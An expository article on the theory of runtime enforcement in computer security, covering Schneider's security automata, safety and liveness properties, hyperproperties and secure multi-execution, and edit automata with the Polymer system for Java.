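# What a runtime monitor can enforce: from security automata to edit automata and shields

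## Executions, policies and monitors

Runtime enforcement makes a computer program obey a rule while it runs. A second mechanism, the monitor, receives each action the program is about to take, compares it with the rule and what has happened so far, and either lets it through or intervenes. Firewalls work this way, and so does the part of an operating system that checks whether a user may open a file. The theory of runtime enforcement is about which rules a monitor can guarantee and which it cannot, however well it is built. The founding paper, Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), dealt with monitors that can only halt a program. Later researchers let monitors drop, replace or add actions, and the same questions now arise for shields, which correct the actions of a controller or a learning agent.

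### The target and its executions

The *target* is the program that the monitor watches. Schneider used the word for anything from a single process to an entire system. An *action* is a step the target takes, which for Schneider could be a single memory access, a procedure call, or an operation that changes who has which permissions. An *execution* is a sequence of actions in the order the target takes them. It may be finite, as when a program copies a file and exits, or infinite, as when an idealised server answers requests forever. The empty execution, in which the target takes no actions, is finite.

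A monitor intercepts each action the target proposes, and the action takes effect only after the monitor passes it on. The monitor can use only the actions so far and the one now proposed. It has no access to what the target will do next, or to what the target would have done with different inputs. Schneider limited the subject to mechanisms that work this way, so a compiler or theorem prover that reads a program's text and reasons about all its possible executions at once is not a monitor in this sense.

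For example, the owner of a mail program may want no message to leave the machine once the program has read a file. The relevant actions are FileRead and Send. The monitor allows a FileRead, records it, and then receives a Send. It has to act before the message leaves the machine, with no information about whether the message contains anything from the file.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

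All of this assumes that the monitor stands between the program and whatever the program acts on. Engineers had worked out what that requires long before there was a theory. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who has a legitimate account and writes programs for the machine. Anderson and a panel of specialists proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. They set three requirements for it.

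The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a target that can rewrite the check can evade it. The system must also always invoke the mechanism. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated this last requirement with being capable of proof.

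On the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, one of the Air Force's options, the hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran without that confinement, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it, which Anderson considered sufficient evidence that it could not protect itself.

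These demands still appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. Its reference-monitor control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, closely follows Anderson's wording. NIST's glossary entry for the *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea from access control to any mechanism that enforces a constraint.

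Schneider assumed similar conditions, namely that the monitor's input corresponds to what the target actually does and that the target cannot alter the monitor's state. The first is harder to meet than it sounds, because a monitor for the mail program enforces the owner's wish only if every way of sending a message registers as a Send, and a large system may offer many ways, some of them hard to find. The field's theorems assume that these conditions hold, so they describe what a monitor could do if nobody could corrupt or bypass it.

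### Policies and properties

A *policy* is a yes-or-no condition on a set of executions. A target satisfies the policy if the condition holds for the set of all executions the target can produce. Policies are defined on sets because some rules cannot be expressed as conditions on individual executions.

The standard example is information flow. Suppose a target holds a secret bit *x* and publishes a bit *y*, and in one particular run both are 1. The target leaks nothing if it always publishes 1, but it reveals the secret if it copies *x* into *y*. Both kinds of target can produce this run, so the run alone can't show whether the secret leaked. Schneider also pointed out that removing executions from a target can make it violate such a policy. A target that can produce every combination of *x* and *y* reveals nothing about *x*, but if one removes the runs in which the two bits differ, anyone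 who reads *y* knows *x*.

A *property* is a policy that one can check on each execution separately. There is some set *P* of valid executions, and the target satisfies the policy exactly when every execution it can produce belongs to *P*:

> the target satisfies the property ⇔ every execution σ of the target has σ ∈ *P*

Following common usage, *P* will stand for the property itself. If a target satisfies a property, removing some of its executions cannot make it violate that property, because the remaining executions were already valid. A monitor observes only the current execution, so properties are the natural policies for it to enforce. As Schneider observed, monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter property, which implies that no information flows. They therefore also stop some harmless executions.

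### When a finite execution counts as finished

The next definitions treat a finite execution as a complete run, after which the target does nothing more. The execution "open" is therefore valid only if the target may open a file and then stop. Under the rule that the target must close every file it opens, "open" is invalid but "open, close" is valid. Extending an invalid execution can thus make it valid.

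Schneider judged prefixes this way because a target may terminate at any point, and the prefix is then its entire observable execution. If a monitor lets "open" through before the matching "close", the target may stop without producing it.

Other writers proceed differently. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, described a common reading on which a finite sequence is a computation still under way. One of the examples there is a one-time access key, which a client may activate, then use at most once, then close. Roşu listed five acceptable sequences:

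- the empty one
- "activate"
- "activate, close"
- "activate, use"
- "activate, use, close"

The list includes "activate" alone because nothing has gone wrong yet. Read as a list of finished runs, it allows a client to leave the key active for good. An owner who wants to be sure that the key gets closed has to remove "activate" and "activate, use". That leaves a different kind of rule, in which a run must pass through sequences that are not on the list to reach one that is.

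*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every execution as an infinite sequence of program states and represents a run that stops by repeating its last state forever. It is useful to check which convention a paper uses, because the same English sentence can describe policies in different classes under different conventions.

### Safety and liveness

Informally, a *safety property* is a rule that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* is a rule that some good thing eventually does. The formal versions turn on whether a violation is beyond repair. Let σ and τ stand for any executions, finite or infinite, and *w* for a finite one, and let *w*τ be *w* followed by τ, where τ may be empty. Then *P* is a safety property when

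> for every σ ∉ *P* there is a finite prefix *w* of σ such that, for every τ, *w*τ ∉ *P*

and a liveness property when

> for every *w* there is a τ such that *w*τ ∈ *P*.

In the first formula, once an execution reaches *w*, it stays invalid whatever the target does afterwards. In the second, every finite execution has some valid continuation. Alpern and Schneider wrote both formulas for infinite executions only. Roşu credits the mixed version of the safety formula to Leslie Lamport and proves it equivalent to two conditions in Schneider's paper, namely that every prefix of a valid execution is valid and that every invalid infinite execution has an invalid finite prefix.

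The file-closing rule is not a safety property, because an execution that violates it can still be extended to a valid one. The execution "open" is invalid, but its only prefixes, the empty execution and "open" itself, both extend to "open, close", which is valid.

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, put the contrast in terms of evidence. Observing a finite prefix of an infinite run can always expose a violation of a safety property, and can never expose a violation of a liveness property. (Their own concern was to carry the distinction over to properties that assign a number, such as a cost, in place of a yes or no.)

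Here is how four rules come out, on the assumption that the actions which would put things right are always open to the target.

| Rule | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No Send after FileRead | Safety | The first Send after a FileRead is the point of no return |
| Service eventually follows every payment | Liveness | After any finite execution the seller can still serve everyone who has paid |
| Never terminate | Liveness | Every finite execution is invalid, and every one has an infinite continuation |
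| The target eventually closes every file it opens | Liveness | A finite execution leaves finitely many files open, and the target can still close them |

None of the last three is also a safety property. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one, which every execution satisfies. If an execution violated a safety property, it would have a prefix with no valid continuation, but under a liveness property every prefix has one.

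The payment rule is easy to confuse with one that Schneider described as an automaton, under which a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except serve that customer. This is a safety property and does not guarantee service, because a seller who takes the money and then stops altogether has not violated it. Adding a deadline to the liveness property "nobody waits for ever" also gives a safety property, such as "nobody waits more than a hundred steps", which is irreparably violated at step one hundred and one. Designers often make this substitution, usually sensibly, but a target that halts at step fifty satisfies the version with the deadline without serving the customer.

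The opposite of "never terminate", "always terminate", is also a liveness property, because every finite execution already satisfies it. No execution can satisfy both, so a conjunction of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider noted in a footnote that Gordon Plotkin, whose topological account of safety and liveness they relied on, was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason. They kept it because, they argued, if some finite execution had no valid continuation, that execution would itself be a bad thing the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. This seems right, but it shows only that the definition could not be looser. They were more tentative about whether it should be tighter, and asked anyone who thought so to produce a property that met the definition but was plainly not liveness.

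### Splitting a property in two

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof also shows how to construct the two.

The safety half, *S*, is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. It consists of the executions whose every finite prefix can be extended to an execution in *P*. The liveness half, *L*, consists of all executions except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. Every execution in *P* is in both *S* and *L*, and any execution in both must be in *P*, because *L* excludes the rest of *S*. The conjunction of the two halves is therefore exactly *P*.

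We still need to show that *L* is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved this with topology, but a shorter proof works when finite executions count in their own right. Let *w* be any finite execution. If *w* has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*, since *L* contains all of *P*. If it has none, then *w* is not in *S*, so *w* itself is in *L*. Either way, *w* extends to a member of *L*, so *L* is a liveness property.

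The recipe also applies to a very small property, which allows the target either to do nothing or to do *a* exactly twice. Only the empty execution and "*a*, *a*" satisfy it. It is not a safety property, because "*a*" is invalid but becomes valid with a second *a*. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation makes "*a*, *a*, *a*" valid. *S* contains the executions whose every prefix can still reach a valid one, which are the empty execution, "*a*" and "*a*, *a*". The original property excludes only "*a*" from *S*, so *L* contains every execution except "*a*". The safety half bars a third *a* and every action other than *a*, and the liveness half bars stopping after one *a*. Halting the target cannot supply a missing second *a*, which illustrates why monitors that can only halt enforce only safety properties.

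When *P* is a liveness property, every finite execution has a continuation in *P*, so the safety half *S* contains every execution. For example, the safety half of "service eventually follows every payment" permits everything, so a monitor that enforced only that half would never intervene.

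## Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

The monitors in Schneider's 2000 paper can only allow the target's next action or halt the target for good. Schneider proved that any policy such a monitor enforces exactly, stopping every invalid execution and no valid one, is a safety property. The proof relies on three limits of these monitors, each of which puts a condition on the policy.

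### From three limits to safety

The monitor observes only the current execution, so its rule for halting tests each execution on its own. The target satisfies the policy when all its executions pass this test. The policy must therefore be a property, which means it is defined by a set *P* of valid executions.

The monitor also cannot see the future. Suppose a finite execution *w* is invalid but has a valid continuation *w*τ. When the target proposes the last action of *w*, the monitor can let it through, but the target may then stop right there and leave an invalid execution behind. If the monitor halts the target instead, the valid execution *w*τ can never happen. Neither choice enforces the policy exactly, so an enforceable policy must contain no such pair. We can call this the *no-repair* condition:

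> for every finite *w* ∉ *P* and every τ, *w*τ ∉ *P*.

Finally, a monitor that intervenes does so after finitely many actions. To prevent an infinite invalid execution, it must refuse some particular action. The prefix ending in that action must itself be invalid, since otherwise the monitor would be refusing a run that could properly have ended there. This is the *finite-rejection* condition:

> for every σ ∉ *P* there is a finite prefix *w* of σ with *w* ∉ *P*.

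By finite rejection, any invalid execution σ has an invalid finite prefix *w*, and by no-repair, every continuation of *w* is also invalid. So every invalid execution has a finite prefix with no valid continuation, which is the definition of a safety property.

The file-closing rule fails the no-repair condition, because a later "close" repairs "open". "Always terminate" meets that condition, since no finite execution is invalid, but it fails finite rejection. Every finite prefix of an infinite run is valid, so the monitor never has grounds to refuse an action. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give a common shorthand for the theorem, "EM only enforces prefix-closed sets", where EM stands for execution monitoring and a set is prefix-closed if it contains every prefix of its members. The shorthand is accurate when all executions are finite, but a little loose when infinite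 ones are allowed. In that case "always terminate" is prefix-closed, yet no halting monitor enforces it exactly.

The theorem gives only a necessary condition. Schneider stated that some safety properties have no halting monitor. One example is a limit in seconds on how long anyone waits for a resource, since time keeps passing after the monitor halts the target. A more trivial example is the property that no execution satisfies. It meets the definition of safety, but even halting the target before its first action produces the empty execution, which violates the property.

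### The security automaton

Schneider used one kind of state machine both to write safety properties down and to enforce them. A *security automaton* consists of

- a countable set *Q* of states
- a set *Q*₀ of initial states, drawn from *Q*
- a countable set *I* of input symbols, which stand for the target's actions
- a transition function δ, which gives, for each state and symbol, the set of states the automaton may move to.

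That last set may contain several states or none, so the automaton keeps track of a set *Q*′ of possible current states. At the start, *Q*′ is *Q*₀. On reading a symbol *s*, the automaton replaces *Q*′ with

> the union of δ(*q*, *s*) over all *q* in *Q*′,

and it rejects the sequence as soon as *Q*′ is empty. It accepts every sequence that it never rejects, whether finite or infinite. An ordinary finite automaton gives its verdict at the end of the input, by checking whether it has reached a designated accepting state, and that would be no use for a run that may never end.

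The sequences a security automaton accepts always form a safety property. An empty set of states has no successors, so once the automaton rejects a sequence at some symbol, it also rejects every continuation. Conversely, every non-empty safety property has a security automaton if we allow enough states. The automaton has one state for each valid finite execution and starts at the empty execution. An action leads from *w* to the next longer execution only if that execution is also valid. Each state therefore records the entire past. Some safety properties need unlimited memory, though Schneider expected that real policies would need little.

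The automaton for the mail program's rule, no Send after a FileRead, needs only two states. In the initial state, *unread*, a FileRead leads to the state *read* and any other action leaves the state unchanged. In *read*, Send has no transition and every other action leaves the state unchanged. The example below runs the automaton on two sequences that differ only in their last action.

| Step | Accepted sequence | States left | Rejected sequence | States left |
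|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | {unread} | | {unread} |
| 1 | Send | {unread} | Send | {unread} |
| 2 | FileRead | {read} | FileRead | {read} |
| 3 | FileRead | {read} | Send | none |

The monitor enforces the rule by simulating the automaton alongside the target and feeding the automaton each action just before the target takes it. In the rejected sequence, the monitor halts the target before the second Send takes effect, so the target has executed only "Send, FileRead", which is valid.

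State diagrams soon become unmanageable, so Schneider encoded the state of larger policies in variables. In one example, based on Lampson's access-control model, the state is a table of who holds which right to which object. The automaton has a transition for an operation only if the table contains the right that the operation requires. Only a user with the control right over an object may grant or withdraw other rights to it, and whoever creates an object receives that control right. The same automaton therefore governs both the use of rights and changes to them.

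The seller who has taken a customer's money is a harder case. For a single customer C, two states are again enough. In *idle*, the action pay(C) leads to *owing*, and any other action leaves the state unchanged. In *owing*, the only transition is serve(C), which leads back to *idle*. The automaton accepts "pay(C), serve(C)" and rejects "pay(C), restock" at the second action. But when the monitor halts the seller for trying to restock, the customer has paid and will get nothing. The automaton can restrict the seller's next action, but it can't make the seller serve the customer. Refusing the payment would not help, because an honest sale starts with the same action.

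Schneider considered a milder response than halting, in which the monitor notifies the target that it has refused a step and the target tries another. This works for some policies but not all. For example, if a policy says nobody may wait more than a hundred steps and the hundredth has passed without service, the notification itself extends the execution past the limit. According to Schneider, a monitor that may choose between halting and notifying enforces no more policies than one that always halts, and a monitor that must notify enforces fewer.

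### Conjunctions and stricter policies

If two monitors run on the same target, an action takes effect only when both automata have a transition for it, so together they enforce the conjunction of their properties. When one monitor halts the target, it cannot violate the other's property, because any prefix of a valid execution is itself valid. Schneider therefore advised designers to write a system's policy as a collection of small automata and place each in the component whose actions it concerns, such as one host in a distributed system. Enforcing each rule then requires trusting only one component, and the components need to communicate less.

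A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original in the sense that it lets no violation through, even when the original is not a safety property. Using a stricter policy is the usual way around the theorem. A monitor that refuses every "open" guarantees that the target closes every file it opens, and one that halts the target after a million actions guarantees that it terminates. But these monitors also prevent good runs that the stricter policy forbids, such as a computation that would have finished one action later. At the extreme, a monitor that never lets the target act satisfies every safety property that has any valid executions.

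### Writing the automaton into the program

A monitor's overhead depends largely on how often it must run. If a policy concerns every change in the target's state, the monitor must intervene at each machine instruction. If it concerns only file operations, the operating system already takes control at each one, so a check there adds little overhead. Another option is to write the check into the target's own code.

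Software-based fault isolation, an earlier technique, protected memory by editing a program before it ran so that it could not use forbidden addresses. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, extended the idea to security automata and built prototypes for Intel x86 and the Java virtual machine. SASI adds variables that hold the automaton's current state and code that runs before the target's instructions. This code simulates a transition of the automaton and halts the program if there is none.

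SASI then simplifies each copy of this code based on the surrounding code. In the mail program, an instruction that neither reads a file nor sends a message needs no added code. Before a file read, SASI has to keep only an instruction that sets the state to *read*, and before a send, only a test that halts the program if the state is *read*.

The target must not be able to alter the new variables or jump past the new code, so the owner has to trust the tool that does the rewriting. A mechanism that modifies the target falls outside Schneider's definition of execution monitoring. But the rewritten program behaves as though an outside monitor could halt it, so rewriting can enforce every policy that a halting monitor can.

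### Policies that compare executions

A monitor, whether inside or outside the target, checks one execution at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies the policies that cannot be enforced this way. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of executions. Each of those sets contains every possible execution of one permitted target, so every policy is a hyperproperty.

Their main example is *noninterference*, a definition of secrecy from Goguen and Meseguer. It requires that removing high-clearance users' commands does not change what low-clearance users observe. As with the secret bit *x*, no single run can show whether a target complies.

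A limit on the mean response time over all executions is not a property, because it can't be checked one execution at a time. Suppose a target has two executions with one request in each, and it answers after 0.4 seconds in one and 1.4 seconds in the other. The mean is 0.9 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. If we remove the faster execution, the target violates the limit, although the remaining execution has not changed. A limit on the mean *within* each execution is a property, but a halting monitor still cannot enforce it exactly, because a quick second answer can bring the mean back under the limit after a slow first one.

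Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties because a finite number of finite runs can prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider called these *hypersafety*, and *k-safety* if *k* runs are always enough. "No Send after FileRead" is 1-safety. Noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety, because two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs prove a leak whatever the program does in other runs. The limit on the mean over all executions is not hypersafety, because further quick runs can always bring the mean down.

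This suggests that a monitor with access to more than one run could enforce policies that Schneider's monitors cannot. Halting can also leak information, which is another reason to look for alternatives. If a monitor stops a program only when the secret has a certain value, anyone who notices that the program has stopped learns something about the secret.

### Running several copies of the program

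Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running the program once for each secrecy level. With two levels, the public copy receives a default value in place of every secret input, and only this copy may produce public outputs. The secret copy receives all the real inputs but may produce only secret outputs. When it needs a public input, it reuses the one the public copy read.

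They illustrated this with a malicious script in a web-based email client. The script puts the text of the user's message into the address of an image, so the owner of the image's server receives the text when the browser requests the image. Under secure multi-execution, the secret copy builds the address with the real text but cannot send the request. The public copy sends the request, but with JavaScript's "undefined" value where the text should be.

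Multi-execution does not need to test whether a program leaks. Public outputs cannot depend on secrets because the copy of the program that produces them never receives any. If that copy never has to wait for the secret one, the timing of public outputs cannot depend on secrets either. Devriese and Piessens proved that if a program is already noninterferent, including in whether it terminates, every run that would normally terminate keeps the same inputs and outputs on each channel. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that such methods change programs silently, without raising an alarm, because neither analyzing the code nor observing its runs can detect violations of noninterference precisely. Every method known at the time for controlling information flow without false alarms relied on multi-execution.

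The most visible cost is computing power. In tests on JavaScript benchmarks with two levels, running the copies one after the other generally at least doubled the time. Running them in parallel on a two-core machine added only 2 to 25 percent to the time but 50 to 100 percent to the memory. (A program that spent much of its time waiting for input and output actually ran faster, because the two copies could wait simultaneously.)

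The other drawbacks concern behaviour. A program that leaks keeps running with altered outputs, which may or may not make sense, and its user may never find out. Programs that run forever can also lose outputs, even if they leak nothing. For example, suppose a program sends one secret output and then loops forever. If the scheduler always runs the public copy first, that copy never finishes, so the secret copy never sends its output. Devriese and Piessens thought a more relaxed scheduler could help, but left open whether it would let secrets leak through timing again.

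*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) proves that a monitor that cannot read a program's code can enforce only hypersafety policies, even if it can run extra copies of the program on inputs of its choice. The result applies to deterministic programs that respond to every input in finite time. It also requires the monitor to respond to each input before it receives the next and to leave programs that comply with the policy unchanged.

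The proof resembles Schneider's. If a program violates the policy, the monitor must change its output on some finite input, and it can have observed only finitely many finite runs before doing so. The monitor would make the same change for any other program with the same runs, including the original output on that input. Since the monitor never changes a compliant program's output, that other program must also violate the policy. A finite set of finite runs is therefore enough to prove the violation, which is the definition of hypersafety.

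Ngo and colleagues showed how to enforce every non-empty hypersafety policy that is *testable*, meaning that a computer can decide whether a finite set of runs proves that a program violates the policy. The monitor compares the current run with runs on other inputs and replaces any output that would prove a violation. For noninterference, the monitor needs only one extra run, on the same input with the secret items removed.

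A monitor's corrections on different inputs must be consistent with one another. Suppose a policy requires opposite inputs to produce opposite outputs, and a program always outputs 0. On input 0, a naive monitor checks what the program does on input 1, finds 0 in both cases, and changes the output to 1. It does the same on input 1, so the monitored program always outputs 1 and still violates the policy. Ngo and colleagues solved this by ordering the inputs. Their monitor leaves the output on input 0 alone and changes the output on input 1 to differ from it, so the monitored program outputs 0 on 0 and 1 on 1.

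This general construction is inefficient because, without a shortcut for the particular policy, it compares each input sequence with every earlier one in an endless list. Noninterference has such a shortcut, but Ngo and colleagues did not find one for the policy that no set of *k* runs may together reveal all *k* shares of a secret.

### Comparing the runs that actually happen

Extra copies of the target are not always possible, for instance when it is a physical device. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) presents monitors that compare only the runs the target produces. It expresses policies in HyperLTL, a logic for statements about how several runs relate over time, and covers only policies about *all* combinations of runs.

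In the parallel setting, a known number of runs proceed side by side. Before they start, the monitor's builder treats enforcement as a game in which the monitor chooses outputs and an environment chooses inputs. The builder works out the positions from which the monitor can still guarantee the policy whatever inputs arrive. During the runs, the monitor leaves the target alone until the target proposes an output that would lead outside those positions. The monitor then takes over and chooses the outputs itself.

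The computation needed for the preparation grows triply exponentially with the number of runs. Coenen and colleagues tested the method on the Bakery protocol, which controls access to a resource that two processes share. The policy required that swapping the processes' roles also swap their treatment. For a pair of runs, building and solving the game took 313 seconds. The monitor then processed runs of 10,000 steps in about 0.15 seconds, even though it had to intervene each time. With more than two runs, the tool had not finished building the game after two hours.

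In the sequential setting, runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number, as when a fitness tracker uploads a new stream of data every day. Coenen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy is enforceable in this setting. Their monitor instead completes the current run correctly in relation to all earlier ones, but does not guarantee that the next run can be completed correctly. In both settings, the guarantee is also weaker than noninterference over all the program's possible runs, because these monitors do not correct a leak that would show only by comparison with a run that never takes place.

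In *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties*, Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues (2025) asked how much information a monitor needs about its target if it can't run extra copies of it. Their running example is a login page that also loads an advertisement from another site. One policy requires the page's publicly visible content to be the same whenever the same user name logs in, so that the password cannot affect it. A monitor with no information about the page can enforce this by forcing the content to a fixed value in every session, but this also alters pages that leaked nothing.

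A second policy protects the address where the page sends login data. In every session, this address must match the one used in at least one session without the advertisement. This is not a hypersafety policy, because a matching session may still occur later, so no finite number of sessions can prove a violation. Hsu and colleagues therefore give the monitor a partial model of the target, which they can obtain by analysing its code. The user lists permitted interventions, such as suppressing an assignment, and a solver searches for a restricted version of the model that satisfies the policy while keeping as much of the original behaviour as it can. If the advertisement then tries to redirect the login data, the monitor finds no such step in the restricted model and suppresses the change.

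The resulting monitors slowed programs by 3.5 to 28 percent. They avoid running extra copies of the program, as secure multi-execution does, but their guarantee holds only for targets that match the model in everything the monitor observes. If the advertisement can do something that the code analysis missed, the guarantee no longer applies.

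## Four kinds of monitor: halting, dropping, adding and editing

Some of the monitors that compare runs replace a target's outputs and let it continue. A monitor that observes only one run can also do more than halt. Schneider's security automaton is a *recogniser*, which reads a sequence of actions and accepts or rejects it. To analyse monitors that do more, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) formally models a monitor as a *transformer*, which reads the sequence the target proposes and produces a second sequence. Only the second sequence takes effect and is visible to the outside world.

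For a monitor that can only halt, its verdicts on actions and its output sequence describe the same behaviour. But only the output sequence can show what should replace a rejected action, because it can contain any actions.

### The four moves

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), the revised version of the paper, has the clearest rules. Each machine has a finite or infinite set of states and one starting state, and its current state and the next action determine its move. Schneider's automaton could track several possible states at once. That is fine when the only result is a verdict, but a transformer has to emit one definite sequence.

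Let *a* be the next action in the input, σ the input after it, and *q* the current state. There are four possible moves:

| Move | Input and state before | Emitted | Input and state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | *a*σ, *q* | *a* | σ, *q*′ |
| Suppress | *a*σ, *q* | nothing | σ, *q*′ |
| Insert | *a*σ, *q* | τ | *a*σ, *q*′ |
| Halt | *a*σ, *q* | nothing | no input, *q* |

Here τ is any finite, non-empty sequence of actions. Inserting is the only move that leaves *a* in the input, so the machine must then handle *a* in its new state. If every new state led to another insertion, the machine would never reach the target's next action.

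The four kinds of monitor differ in which moves they have:

- A *truncation automaton* can accept or halt. A function δ gives the next state for some combinations of action and state, and the machine halts on the rest. This is Schneider's monitor, recast as a transformer.
- A *suppression automaton* can also suppress. A second function, ω, marks each combination that δ covers with a plus (emit the action) or a minus (drop it).
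- An *insertion automaton* can accept, insert or halt. It has δ and a function γ, which gives the actions to insert and the next state. No combination may have a value under both functions, since the machine would then have two possible moves.
- An *edit automaton* has all three functions and all four moves.

(Ligatti and colleagues call all four "security automata", a name that earlier writers kept for machines like the first.)

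Each machine's available moves limit what it can output. A truncation automaton always outputs a prefix of its input. A suppression automaton can drop actions, but the remaining ones stay in order. An insertion automaton outputs a prefix of the input with extra actions before, between or after the original ones. An edit automaton can turn any non-empty input into any finite sequence, because it can suppress every input action and insert any others. None of the four can take back an action it has already emitted.

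These monitors also can't act until the target attempts its next action. If the target opens a file and then stops, an insertion automaton that has allowed the "open" can no longer add a "close". Bauer and colleagues suggested rewriting programs to produce a special "stop" action just before they exit. They also proposed a timeout with the same effect for programs that loop forever without taking any action that matters to the policy.

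### One input, four outputs

Suppose the mail program's owner relaxes the rule. After a FileRead the program may still send messages, but only once it has taken the action Warn, which shows the owner a warning. One warning covers the rest of the run. The program proposes

> FileRead, Send, Warn, Send

and breaks the rule at the first Send, because the warning comes too late.

All four machines have the states *unread*, *read* and *warned*. A FileRead takes each machine from *unread* to *read*, and a Warn takes it from *read* to *warned*. The machines differ in what they do with a Send in the state *read*. The truncation automaton halts. The suppression automaton drops the Send and stays in *read*. The insertion automaton inserts a Warn, moves to *warned* and then accepts the Send. The edit automaton also inserts a Warn, but it moves to a fourth state, *warned early*. There it accepts everything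 except the target's own next Warn, which it suppresses as redundant before moving to *warned*.

| Next action | Truncation | Suppression | Insertion | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FileRead | FileRead | FileRead | FileRead | FileRead |
| Send | halts | nothing | Warn, Send | Warn, Send |
| Warn | | Warn | Warn | nothing |
| Send | | Send | Send | Send |
| **Whole output** | FileRead | FileRead, Warn, Send | FileRead, Warn, Send, Warn, Send | FileRead, Warn, Send, Send |

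All four outputs obey the rule. The truncation automaton stops both messages, and the suppression automaton drops the first. The other two deliver both messages, though the insertion automaton shows the owner a second warning. The edit automaton's output contains the same four actions as the input, with the middle two swapped. It inserted a Warn with no information that the target would propose one, and its output would have been the same if the target never had.

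A designer could have chosen other transitions. For example, the suppression automaton could halt at the first Send, and an edit automaton can behave like any of the other three.

The main example in both papers is a market in which anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. The edit automaton suppresses whichever of the two actions comes first and records the number in its state. If a customer takes three apples and then pays for three, the automaton emits "take(3), pay(3)" when the payment arrives. If the customer pays first, browses and then takes the apples, the automaton emits the browsing at once and "take(3), pay(3)" after it. If a customer takes apples and then does anything other than pay for them, the automaton emits a warning and halts without emitting the "take". Since *n* can be any number, this automaton has infinitely many states.

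### Two moves are enough

An edit automaton needs only two of its four moves, inserting and suppressing. Ligatti and colleagues noted in 2003 that it could accept an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and that suppressing everything from some point on would have the effect of halting. They kept accepting and halting as separate moves because these make an automaton simpler to specify and generally faster to run.

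In their 2009 article, *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies*, they removed both. A single function takes the current state and the next action, and returns a new state along with either one action to emit or a mark meaning "nothing". This leaves two rules:

In state *q* with input *a*σ, an **insert** step emits one action *a*′, keeps the input *a*σ and moves to *q*′. From the same state and input, a **suppress** step emits nothing, reduces the input to σ and moves to *q*′.

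The emitted action *a*′ can be any action, including *a* itself. To accept *a*, the automaton emits a copy of it and moves to an intermediate state, where it suppresses the original. Without the intermediate state, it would have no record that it had emitted the copy and would emit it again. To halt, the automaton enters a state that it never leaves, where it suppresses every action. It inserts a longer sequence one action at a time.

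In the example above, the edit automaton now needs three steps to deal with the first Send:

| State | Emitted | The Send in the input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *read* | Warn | stays | *warned early* |
| *warned early* | Send | stays | *sending* |
| *sending* | nothing | removed | *warned early* |

Halting and endless suppression produce the same output, and the model includes nothing else. On a real computer, though, a target whose actions are all suppressed may keep using the processor. The reduction also requires both powers. Truncation and insertion automata still need a separate halting move, because neither can suppress a single action and continue.

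### Polymer

*Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) describes Polymer, a working system that applies the model to Java programs. A Java program consists largely of *methods* (named procedures) and runs as *bytecode*, instructions for a program called the Java virtual machine. In Polymer, an action is a call to a method. The user lists the methods that might affect security, and a tool rewrites them to pass control to the monitor immediately before and after their own code runs. The tool rewrites Java's standard libraries before the virtual machine starts and the target's code as it loads.

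*A Language and System for Composing Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2004) explains why the added code goes inside the methods and not at the places that call them. A program can call the same method from many places, and it is often impossible to tell before the program runs which method a call will reach. A check inside the method runs wherever the call came from.

The monitor could not intercept everything. Sun's Java system replaced calls to the square-root method with its own machine code, which bypassed the check, and it would not start if the tool had altered certain basic methods. Bauer and colleagues also pointed out that while Polymer sets up a policy, it enforces a trivial one that allows everything. These gaps don't seem serious for an ordinary policy, but they show how hard it is to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

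A Polymer policy is a Java class that defines up to three methods. The first, *query*, receives the call that the target is about to make and returns one of six responses, called *suggestions*. The second, *accept*, runs just before Polymer follows a suggestion, and the third, *result*, receives the call's return value. A policy should update its records only in *accept* and *result*. If it updated them in *query* and another policy overruled its suggestion, the records would describe something that never happened.

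Ligatti (2006), in *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, matched the six suggestions to the moves of an edit automaton:

| Suggestion | What Polymer does | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Runs the call without involving the policy further | Accept |
| OK | Runs the call and lets the policy update its records | Accept |
| Insert | Runs some other code, then queries the policy again about the same call | Insert |
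| Replace | Skips the call and gives the target a value that the policy supplies | Suppress |
| Exception | Skips the call and raises an error that the target can catch | Suppress |
| Halt | Skips the call and stops the target | Suppress |

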